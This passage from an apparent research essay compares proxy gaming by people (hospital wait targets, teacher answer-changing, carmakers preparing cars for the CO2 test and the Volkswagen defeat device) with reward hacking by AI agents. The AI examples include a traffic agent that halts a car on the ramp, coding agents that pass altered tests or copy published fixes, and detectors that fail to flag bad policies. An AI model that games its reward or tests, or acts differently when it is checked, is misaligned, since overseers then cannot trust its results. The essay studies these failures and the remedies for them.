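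One possible explanation is that the English proxy was closer to its goal. Long waits can harm patients directly, whereas a higher test score does nothing for a child who hasn't learned anything. Gruber and colleagues tested part of this and found that, across 36 groups of diagnoses, the target reduced deaths most where it shortened waits most. When they compared days with more and less crowded wards, the effect on admissions varied a lot but the effect on deaths did not. This suggests that faster care saved lives and the extra admissions didn't, although they caution in their summary for VoxEU that these comparisons are not causal. A later English study of over five million patients also linked longer waits to deaths, with one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours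 in the ED before hospital admission*. Nobody has tested whether the closer proxy explains why England's results differed from Chicago's.

The available shortcuts also differed. In Chicago, a teacher could raise scores by changing pupils' answers. Cheating there was 65% less common in mixed-grade classes, where the teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers. It was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, but only third-grade teachers were allowed to do this, so the grade may explain some of the difference. These are associations within Chicago, but they fit the idea that people cheat more when it is easy.

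Staff in England seem to have rarely falsified waiting times. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of recorded waits, since some digits would appear too often if staff were rounding times down. They estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which makes little sense if they could freely change the records. The common English shortcut required staff to move a real patient out of a crowded department, which may have preserved some of the benefit, but this is conjecture.

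Professional norms are a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence. Gruber and colleagues argue that hospitals care about survival and will treat someone with a life-threatening knife wound immediately, whatever the target. In Chicago, cheating was more likely in a class if other classes in the same school had cheated. This might reflect local norms, or equally one principal or test coordinator changing answers for several classes. None of these studies measured norms separately from incentives.

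The evidence on auditing is better, but it is more about detecting cheating than deterring it. The Chicago retests exposed false gains, and the district used the results to begin disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt think that safeguards like those used for American college entrance tests could greatly reduce such cheating at fairly low cost. They did not test whether the retests or the punishments reduced it.

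Punishing people for cheating makes gaming a target riskier. Punishing them for missing the target gives them a reason to game it, though it can also make them work harder on the real problem. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives some evidence on the combined effect by comparing England and Wales. Both countries wanted ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England made the target part of a public star rating that damaged the reputation of services that failed. By the year ending in March 2005, the worst English service reported 71%, while Wales had remained at about 50%. The countries differed in other ways, and some of the English improvement may have come from gaming.

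The size of the penalties doesn't explain why England did better than Chicago. English managers faced fines and a real prospect of losing their jobs, while Chicago did not carry out its most severe threat against any elementary school. If harm depended only on the stakes, we would expect England to have done worse.

### Measuring gaming and harm separately

More gaming doesn't necessarily mean more net harm. Gaming is a way of improving the proxy, while net harm is the overall effect on the goal, counting both the benefits of pursuing the target and the side effects. The four-hour target led to placeholder admissions but also to fewer deaths. In the eye department, patients lost their sight because of gaming. In ACCORD, the diabetes trial, more patients died even though no one gamed the measurement.

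A study that counts only shortcuts can therefore mistake an overall benefit for a harm. Placeholder admissions might have risen with the strength of the English target even as mortality fell, and a graph of those admissions alone would have suggested that a stronger target did more harm. Researchers could make the same mistake with an AI system if they count its exploits without measuring the results, whether or not it faces restraints like those on doctors and teachers.

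The English target's costs matter as well as its main benefit. The target raised the cost of treatment over 30 days by about 5%, largely because the government paid hospitals for the extra admissions. Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasted one year and no further costs followed. British benchmarks for the value of a year of life to the health service range from $28,000 to $42,000, so on these assumptions the policy was at the edge of what Britain normally considers good value. A version with the shorter waits but without the placeholder admissions would have looked considerably better.

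## Europe's carbon dioxide test for cars: a certified limit under growing pressure

The proxy is easier to compare with the goal for European cars than for the four-hour target, which Gruber and colleagues had to judge by estimating what would have happened without it. Every new car model has an official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure from a laboratory test. Because nearly all the carbon in fuel turns into CO2, anyone who records fuel and distance can calculate what the car emits on the road. Carmakers also have to pass a formal check before they can sell a car, which makes this the human-run case closest to a verified bound. Dose again means the stakes, here the fines and taxes that depend on the official figure.

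### The limit, the test and the check

In 2007 the European Commission proposed limiting each carmaker's new cars to an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and the limit became law in 2009. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) gives the formula for each car sold as *e* − 0.046 × (*w* − 1370), where *e* is the car's official emissions in grams per kilometre and *w* is its weight in kilograms. The average over a year's sales must be 130 or less, so every extra 100 kilograms of weight adds 4.6 grams to a car's allowance. Fines start at €5 per car for the first excess gram and reach €95 for each gram above 134. A carmaker that had stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed €1,280 per car, when the average car cost €22,250.

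This formula serves as the safety specification. The world model is the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory procedure that stands in for real driving. A professional driver drives the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a treadmill for cars, while equipment captures the exhaust. A separate test, in which the car coasts to a stop, helps determine how much resistance the treadmill should apply. The verifier is the test facilities together with the national authorities that approve cars based on the results.

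The comparison is loose because the NEDC is one scenario rather than a mathematical description of all the ways people drive, and nobody proved anything about emissions outside it. A pass meant that one specially prepared car had produced a certain figure when driven in a set way. A certificate that was correct for the laboratory could therefore still be badly wrong about emissions on the road.

### Legal ways to lower the figure

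Many of the methods for getting a better result were legal, or at least not explicitly banned. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Carmakers could also tune an engine to run especially efficiently at the speeds in the test cycle. They paid the outside facilities that ran the tests, so those facilities had little incentive to be strict.

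None of this changed the car that customers drove or what it cost to build. A more efficient engine raises the cost of every car, whereas preparing a test car is mostly a one-off expense. Reynaert and Sallee add that techniques developed for one model would probably work on most others. Consistent with this, they found that the gap between test and road results grew for all the major brands, while the spread between models hardly changed.

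### The gap year by year

For years, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the gap between cars' real-world and official emissions. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 data sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The average gap, as a percentage of the official figure, grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017.

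The table shows their yearly estimates for new cars in the EU. The real-world figures are based on fuel use that drivers log on the German website Spritmonitor.de, and they give a slightly smaller gap than the 15 sources combined. The last column lists the main policy changes, mostly using Reynaert and Sallee's dates.

| Year | Official (g/km) | Real-world (g/km) | Gap | Change in policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
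| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% | |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% | |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% | |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% | |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% | |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% | |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% | Commission announces the EU limit |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% | France and Spain tie car taxes to CO2 |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% | EU limit becomes law; Germany changes its road tax |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% | Netherlands ties registration tax to CO2 |
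| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% | |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% | Limit covers 65% of each carmaker's sales |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% | 75% of sales |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% | 80% of sales |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% | All sales |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% | |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% | New laboratory test begins in September |

The gap widened by about one percentage point a year before 2007 and by about three points a year from 2007 to 2015. Carmakers were under some pressure even in the early years, because they had a voluntary agreement to cut emissions and had to use the official fuel figures in their advertising.

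Real-world emissions also fell faster after 2007, dropping by 17 grams in ten years compared with only 2 grams in the previous six. The official figure fell by 40 grams over those ten years, so more than half of the certified reduction did not occur on the road. This failure differs from the one in ACCORD, where patients did worse under the stricter target, because new cars did become cleaner.

### How much of the improvement was gaming

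Reynaert and Sallee estimated the gap between official and actual fuel use from 24 million fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. Each driver used a fuel card and entered the odometer reading at the pump. Cars released in 1998 used around 12% more fuel than their official rating, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. From this they calculated that about 65% of the official gains in fuel economy since the policies began were false.

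In the other study, Reynaert examined how carmakers had lowered their official emissions figures. They could have changed prices to sell more of their cleaner models, made cars smaller and less powerful, adopted better technology or gamed the test. Average official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, while the average car became slightly heavier and 4% more powerful, and diesel's share of sales stayed at 56%. This left technology and gaming as the main explanations.

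To separate real technology from gaming, Reynaert estimated how quickly emissions fell each year for cars of the same weight, size and power. According to the official ratings, annual progress was 2.6 percentage points faster after 2007 than before. When Reynaert used on-road emissions for the same cars, annual progress sped up by only 0.8 points. About 30% of the extra progress therefore came from real technology, and Reynaert attributes the other 70% to gaming.

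The true shares could be quite different, because the standard errors are 0.9 points for the official estimate and 0.3 points for the on-road one. The two studies also use the same Dutch fuel data, so they aren't independent evidence. The ICCT's yearly figures, which rely on German drivers, imply that about 57% of the official improvement between 2007 and 2017 did not occur on the road. The methods and years differ, but all three calculations put the false share above half.

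Reynaert then used an economic model of the car market to simulate the EU limit on its own, without the national taxes. Actual CO2 emissions fell by 5% in the simulation, against a target of 18%. Both gaming and the weight allowance contributed to the shortfall. With the same limit for light and heavy cars, carmakers would have relied more on selling cleaner models, and emissions would have fallen by 11%. Reynaert adds in a 2021 summary of the paper that stricter enforcement would have cost carmakers and buyers more but left society better off overall.

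It is less clear that gaming hurt car buyers. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel expenses. But honest compliance would have made cars more expensive or pushed buyers towards models they liked less. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers were better off with gaming, even when it completely fooled them about fuel use. On this account, gaming mainly harmed the climate, which the limit was meant to protect.

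### Could something else explain the gap?

Tietge and colleagues cite studies that attribute more than a third of the gap between test results and real driving to the resistance values that carmakers supplied for the treadmill, and more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. When independent organisations measured the resistance themselves, they got higher values than the carmakers had submitted. Tietge and colleagues say that air conditioning also contributes. Almost all new cars have it, and it uses energy on the road but stays off during the test. They also list entertainment systems and engines that switch off at traffic lights, which help more in the test than in real driving.

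The gap could also have grown because official emissions fell, which makes any fixed difference larger as a percentage. This effect is small. If cars had always emitted 12 grams more on the road than in the test, as they did in 2001, the gap in 2017 would have been 10%. The actual difference that year was 44 grams.

A change in the mix of vehicles doesn't explain the growing gap either. Reynaert and Sallee compared versions of the same model released in different years and controlled for fuel type, annual distance and the time of driving. The gap for cars released in 2014 was still 41 percentage points larger than for cars from 1998 or earlier, compared with 43 points without controls. When they also controlled for the car's age, the increase was 34 points.

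Driving habits would have had to change enormously. When the Netherlands cut its daytime motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 kilometres per hour, CO2 emissions from petrol and diesel cars fell by only about 3%, or 5 grams per kilometre, according to TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute. Reynaert and Sallee also did not find that the gap grew faster for diesels, which are more efficient, as it should have if people drove more carelessly when a car used less fuel.

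Tietge and colleagues report that the gap for a model tended to jump when the carmaker launched a new generation of it. Drivers' habits can't easily explain that timing, so it also points to the test. In the United States, where the rules for test cars are more explicit, the gap grew much less, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. The American standard was also less demanding, so this comparison can't show whether Europe's gap grew more because its rules were looser or because its standard was more demanding.

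There is strong evidence that the gap grew because carmakers had more to gain from a low figure. The evidence is much weaker on how steeply the gap rises with pressure, or whether there is a threshold. The EU limit and the national taxes arrived at nearly the same time, and the policy gave all carmakers similar incentives, so there was no group with lower stakes to compare with. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive for this reason, though they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation. The gap may also have grown partly because engineers had more time to find new tricks as the years passed.

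The gap stopped growing after 2015, and nobody knows exactly why. Tietge and colleagues suggest that carmakers had met their target and faced little pressure until the next one in 2020. They also consider it possible that carmakers had used up most of the flexibilities in the old test, or that public scrutiny deterred them from going further. If carmakers had used up those flexibilities, higher stakes alone would have led to little additional gaming, but a broader search for ways to game the test might have led to more.

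### Software that recognized the test

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device in its diesel cars. The device was software that recognized the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. The scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which pollute the local air, not CO2, so it doesn't explain the gap in the table, although European authorities used the same driving cycle to check both kinds of emissions.

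A defeat device works differently from taping up a test car. Putting the mirrors back, using normal tyres and choosing more typical speeds would bring laboratory measurements closer to what the car emits on the road. A defeat device would undermine that improved test too, as long as the software could still recognize the test. When a system can behave differently during the check, the verifier needs tests that the system can't distinguish from normal use, as well as a more realistic world model.

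The boundary isn't completely sharp, because Reynaert lists software that runs the engine in a special test programme among the ways carmakers gamed their CO2 ratings. There is also no evidence here that tighter CO2 limits led to Volkswagen's decision, so the case can't show what happens under strong pressure from those limits. It is better evidence about the search for ways to pass a test, because it shows that human engineers found and used a qualitatively different one.

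Punishing one company is easier than punishing an industry. Reynaert and Sallee note that American regulators quickly forced Volkswagen's non-compliant cars off the market, which they could hardly have done with most new cars. They suspect that European carmakers felt safer gaming the CO2 test because their competitors were doing the same. According to Reynaert, it emerged after the Volkswagen scandal that most carmakers in the EU were breaking limits on local pollutants.

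The EU responded to the nitrogen oxide problem by testing cars on real roads. The tests became mandatory for most new cars after September 2019.

### A new test and a fuel meter in every car

The EU replaced its old laboratory test for CO2 with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The new procedure gives combustion cars official CO2 figures about 21% higher than the old one did. Since 2021, new cars with an engine have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel.

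*Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) contains the first results from these meters. Among cars registered in 2021, real-world emissions exceeded the official figure by 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels. The European Commission concludes that the new test roughly halved the gap. The report's sample covered only 7% of the cars registered that year and contained too many heavy cars, mainly from a few manufacturers.

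*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses data on about 8 million cars to estimate a gap of 18% for combustion cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The increase could be an early sign that carmakers are learning to exploit the new test, but one point is too small a change to tell, especially as the 2023 data cover just 13% of registrations.

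Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that can be charged from the mains, are a much bigger problem. The Commission found that those registered in 2021 emitted 139 grams per kilometre on the road, 3.5 times the official 40 grams and only 23% less than conventional cars. In September 2026 the European Environment Agency published data on cars registered up to 2024. T&E, which campaigns for cleaner transport, found in its analysis *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that the 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted 145 grams on the road, against 24 in the official test.

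Most of this discrepancy comes from the official figure's "utility factor", the share of the distance that the regulator expects people to drive on electricity. Drivers charge their cars much less than expected, so a laboratory can measure the engine and battery perfectly and still certify a figure that is far too low. Carmakers benefit from the error, since selling a plug-in hybrid lowers their official average by much more than it lowers real emissions.

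As a result, official figures still exaggerate progress. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real-world emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from the growing number of battery electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the real one by 1%. An electric car has no exhaust, so its official figure of zero is also accurate on the road, though it omits emissions from generating the electricity.

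The EU decided to tighten the utility factor in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. TNO expected the gap for plug-in hybrids to shrink from around 300% to about 200% in 2027, which would still leave real emissions at three times the official figure. T&E reported in September 2026 that carmakers were lobbying to cancel the second step.

The fuel meters have made the gap visible, but as of mid-2026 whether a carmaker met its target still depended on the official values, not the meter readings. Anyone who proposes monitoring AI systems while they run likewise has to decide what should happen when the readings contradict the certificate. EU law requires the Commission to assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each carmaker's results for real-world emissions. That adjustment would give carmakers a reason to influence the meters, and Tietge and colleagues had already recommended testing cars in use,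 partly to check that the meters are accurate.

These repairs have been slow. The ICCT reported in 2012 that the gap had tripled in nine years, but the new test didn't apply to all new cars until 2018, and the gap kept growing for several years in between.

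## Simulated traffic, epidemic, game and insulin control: raising an AI agent's capability

In the medical trials, Chicago's schools, England's emergency departments and Europe's car industry, the dose or the stakes rose while people's abilities stayed about the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) instead kept the reward fixed and made AI agents more capable. It is the standard source for the claim that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, and it does support that claim, but the true reward fell in only five of its nine tasks. The result is also dated, because each agent was a small neural network that learned a single task.

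Pan and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The agent's resulting rule for choosing actions is called its policy. They trained each agent on a proxy reward and separately recorded a true reward, which represented what the designer wanted. In this section, "dose" means the agent's capability.

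### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. One road has a ramp where cars merge onto a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then one. In the epidemic simulator, the agent raises, lowers or maintains COVID-19 restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. In the insulin simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

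Pan and colleagues built three kinds of error into the proxy rewards. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

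The table lists the nine tasks and what happened as the models grew.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
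| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

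Pan and colleagues found four phase transitions, which are capability levels at which an agent switches to a different strategy and the true reward falls sharply. In the insulin task, the true reward fell without a phase transition.

### Why a larger model stops the merging car

The best-known example is the highway merge. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. When a car joins from the ramp, the cars behind it on the highway have to slow down. Smaller models merged anyway, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car they controlled so that it never merged. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered it, no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. But the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destinations, so the average commute became longer.

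Both can happen at once, as in this invented example. Suppose 20 highway cars drive at 20 metres per second while a 21st car merges at 15. The average speed is 19.8. If the 21st car stops on the ramp instead and the others speed up to 25, the average rises to 23.8. When the car merges, a one-kilometre trip takes 51 seconds on average. When it stops, the others need only 40 seconds each, but after it has waited ten minutes the average for all 21 cars is already 67 seconds and still rising.

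Average speed and commute time diverge because a car's speed can't fall below zero, while its commute time has no upper limit. A stopped car therefore lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits. In this example, stopping the car raises the average speed, which is the proxy, if each highway car gains more than 0.75 metres per second.

It is less obvious why this took a larger model. Holding a car still requires little skill, and presumably even the smaller networks could have represented that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper without new experiments on AI models, distinguishes the policies a system can represent from those a particular search discovers. In the merge, the larger models seem to have been better at discovering the exploit, though the smaller ones could probably have carried it out too. If so, a small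 model's good behaviour is weak evidence that no exploit exists.

### Four ways to make an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the effective search space of policies available to the agent, which is closer to search breadth than to the stakes in the human cases. They didn't measure this space directly, but varied four things that should affect it.

The main one was model size. Across all nine tasks they changed the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. A larger network isn't always a more capable agent, so they also varied three other things, each in one environment:

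- Training time. In Riverraid with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.
- Action resolution. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the agent's chosen accelerations more or less coarsely. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.
- Observation quality. In the epidemic simulator, they increased the rate of random testing. With better information the agent earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

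In the traffic and epidemic checks, someone watching only the proxy would have seen almost no change while the outcome got worse. The count of five in nine treats Riverraid as a task without a fall, but its true reward held up only as the model grew and fell with longer training. Longer training can mean pushing harder on a known strategy as well as finding new ones, so these experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of pressure from that of search breadth.

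### Why the true reward did not always fall

In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Although Riverraid is a shooting game, both rewards rose with model size, because larger models flew more skilfully, lived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing. Individual agents can therefore hack the reward even when the average trend is good.

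The other three cases without a fall were all misweightings, so only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a fall, compared with four of the five ontological and scope errors. These numbers are too small to establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Suppose the true reward penalizes each unit of commute time and each unit of acceleration equally, and the proxy gives acceleration a tenth of its proper weight. A policy that smooths traffic and reduces both commute time and acceleration will improve both rewards. A policy that saves one unit of commute time but adds five units of acceleration raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 4. Whether greater capability does harm depends on which kind of policy the agent finds. Wahi argues more generally that a method that reaches further from its starting behaviour may move in a direction where the score is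 still accurate.

Two of the five falls also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic task, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their failure was political, because the public may resent restrictions when few infections are visible. In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, which larger models reduced by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger model's treatment cost more overall.

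Many patients would prefer the larger model's treatment. This differs greatly from ACCORD, where more patients died under the stricter target. The three traffic failures are more convincing, since few people want a traffic system that raises average speed by leaving someone stuck on a ramp.

### Proxies that tracked the true reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether the agents went wrong only because the proxies were bad from the start. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs of each policy they examined, early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower in the trained agents, but it was usually still clearly positive, even in tasks where reward hacking occurred. The exception was the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative, so this most famous example is not the best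 evidence that hacking can occur despite a positive correlation.

However, the correlation depends on whose behaviour one measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a model of human driving in the same simulator and found that higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary traffic data would not reveal the problem, which is an example of Goodhart's law in its extremal form.

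Laidlaw and colleagues prove how far a positive correlation can protect the true reward. Let *r* be the correlation under some base policy, such as human driving, and let *D* measure how much the new policy's visited states and actions differ from the base policy's (it is the square root of a quantity known as the chi-squared divergence). If both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, then:

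true gain ≥ (proxy gain − *D* × √(1 − *r*²)) / *r*

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 at a distance of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If a more capable agent raises the proxy gain to 1.1 by moving to a distance of 2, the lower bound on the true gain falls to −0.125, so the correlation no longer rules out the possibility that the agent has made things worse.

This suggests that penalizing the agent for straying from the base policy could limit the damage. In the traffic simulator, agents trained on the proxy with such a penalty produced shorter commutes than the human driving model, while agents trained on it without the penalty produced far longer ones.

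### Looking for bad policies without the true reward

Pan and colleagues also asked whether an automatic detector could recognize a bad policy when nobody can observe the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually a fairly small model that performed acceptably, and an unknown one. The detector compared the two policies' actions and flagged the unknown policy if they differed too much.

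Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. Every baseline detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and different detectors worked best on different tasks. These detectors were simple first attempts, so the results show only that detection is hard with these methods.

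Laidlaw and colleagues' work on the insulin simulator suggests one reason comparing actions is unreliable. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can look almost identical to it, yet over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A detector that compared patients' glucose levels would be more likely to detect the difference.

### Repeats in the same simulators

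Later researchers have used these environments mainly to test remedies for reward hacking. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on flawed proxies with no penalty for straying, the agents hacked the reward in all three simulators below. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better, and figures are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
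| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues swapped Pan and colleagues' two insulin rewards, so the insulin column does not replicate the original result. Their true reward is the patient's health, and their proxy rewards saving money on insulin. By their standard, the larger models in the original study would presumably have counted as improvements, leaving four falls instead of five.

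Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, again found agents blocking the ramp. They corrected the proxies using simulated human preferences between pairs of runs and tested whether the repaired rewards still worked after longer training. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, performance stayed the same or improved. In the insulin simulator it eventually got worse, so a repair that works at one level of optimization can fail at a higher one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested another remedy, using one network size per environment.

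These studies show quite clearly that the simulators produce reward hacking. They add much less evidence that hacking grows with capability, because none of them repeated the experiment on model size.

Five in nine also can't serve as an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues built the errors by hand. But such errors also arise unintentionally. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for epidemic, insulin and highway-driving tasks. Even when given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a reward function that ranked outcomes differently.

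### Larger models and the search for a threshold

Several groups have since varied model size while training language models with reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the closest parallel to a phase transition. They trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on programming problems whose automatic tests had three loopholes. The smallest model hardly learned to hack, with a hacking rate of 0.08, while a model with 14 billion parameters approached 0.65.

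Pan and colleagues' finding does not generalize to a rule that larger models always hack more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all exploited a weak grader. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit the proxy, and size was one of several factors that seemed to matter. Larger models hacked less in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and so did stronger coding agents in *SpecBench* (2026), but the problem did not disappear in either case.

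The phase transitions are also hard to locate precisely. The researchers trained only a few model sizes near each one, so a steep but smooth decline could look like a jump. The change of strategy at the merge is better evidence of a real break than the shape of the curve, because stopping a car is a different kind of behaviour from merging slowly.

Random variation between training runs makes the problem worse. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Onset varied substantially between runs with identical settings, so a threshold estimated from a single run at each model size could be wrong.

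But SimHack also gives some reason to think such transitions can come with warning. Pan and colleagues argued that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case of reward hacking. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when a model with 4 billion would start hacking. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the larger model. The simulator predicts how quickly a known kind of exploit spreads during training on a known set of problems, so it would not have helped a designer who had never considered that the agent might stop the car.

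## Coding agents in 2025 and 2026: do more capable models cheat more?

A coding agent is a language model that reads instructions, then writes and runs programs over many steps, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents each did a single task. The goal is usually working software, and the proxy is usually a set of automated tests. "Dose" again means the agent's capability.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, and argue that stronger optimization pushes models towards whatever earns a simple score with the least effort. However, a more capable model can also do more of the work honestly, so it needs shortcuts less. Only measurement can show which effect is larger, and the results from 2025 and 2026 conflict.

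Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. It could become more frequent, more elaborate or more harmful, and these can change independently. For example, a model that cheats in ten of a hundred runs and is caught every time may do less harm than one that cheats in two without anyone noticing.

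### Studies that disagree about frequency

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects), and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a function that adds two numbers, while a test passes only if the function returns five for two plus two. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any pass counted as cheating.

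When one test result per task was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. It cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks when the tests also contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

This design can exaggerate the effect of capability because it counts only successful cheating. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that follows the instructions.

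Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 analysis from the coding-software company Cursor, looks at agents that find a published fix instead of working one out. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had done this in 63% of its successful attempts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Jain reran the benchmark with access to the known fixes largely blocked, the score fell by less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 and by 14.1 points for Opus 4.8.

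The table shows the falls, in percentage points, on another version called SWE-bench Multilingual. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does.

| Effort | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | | 3.3 | 5.2 | | |
| Medium | | 1.6 | 4.0 | | 1.1 |
| High | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Extra high | | 5.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
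| Maximum | 0.3 | 4.3 | 9.1 | | |

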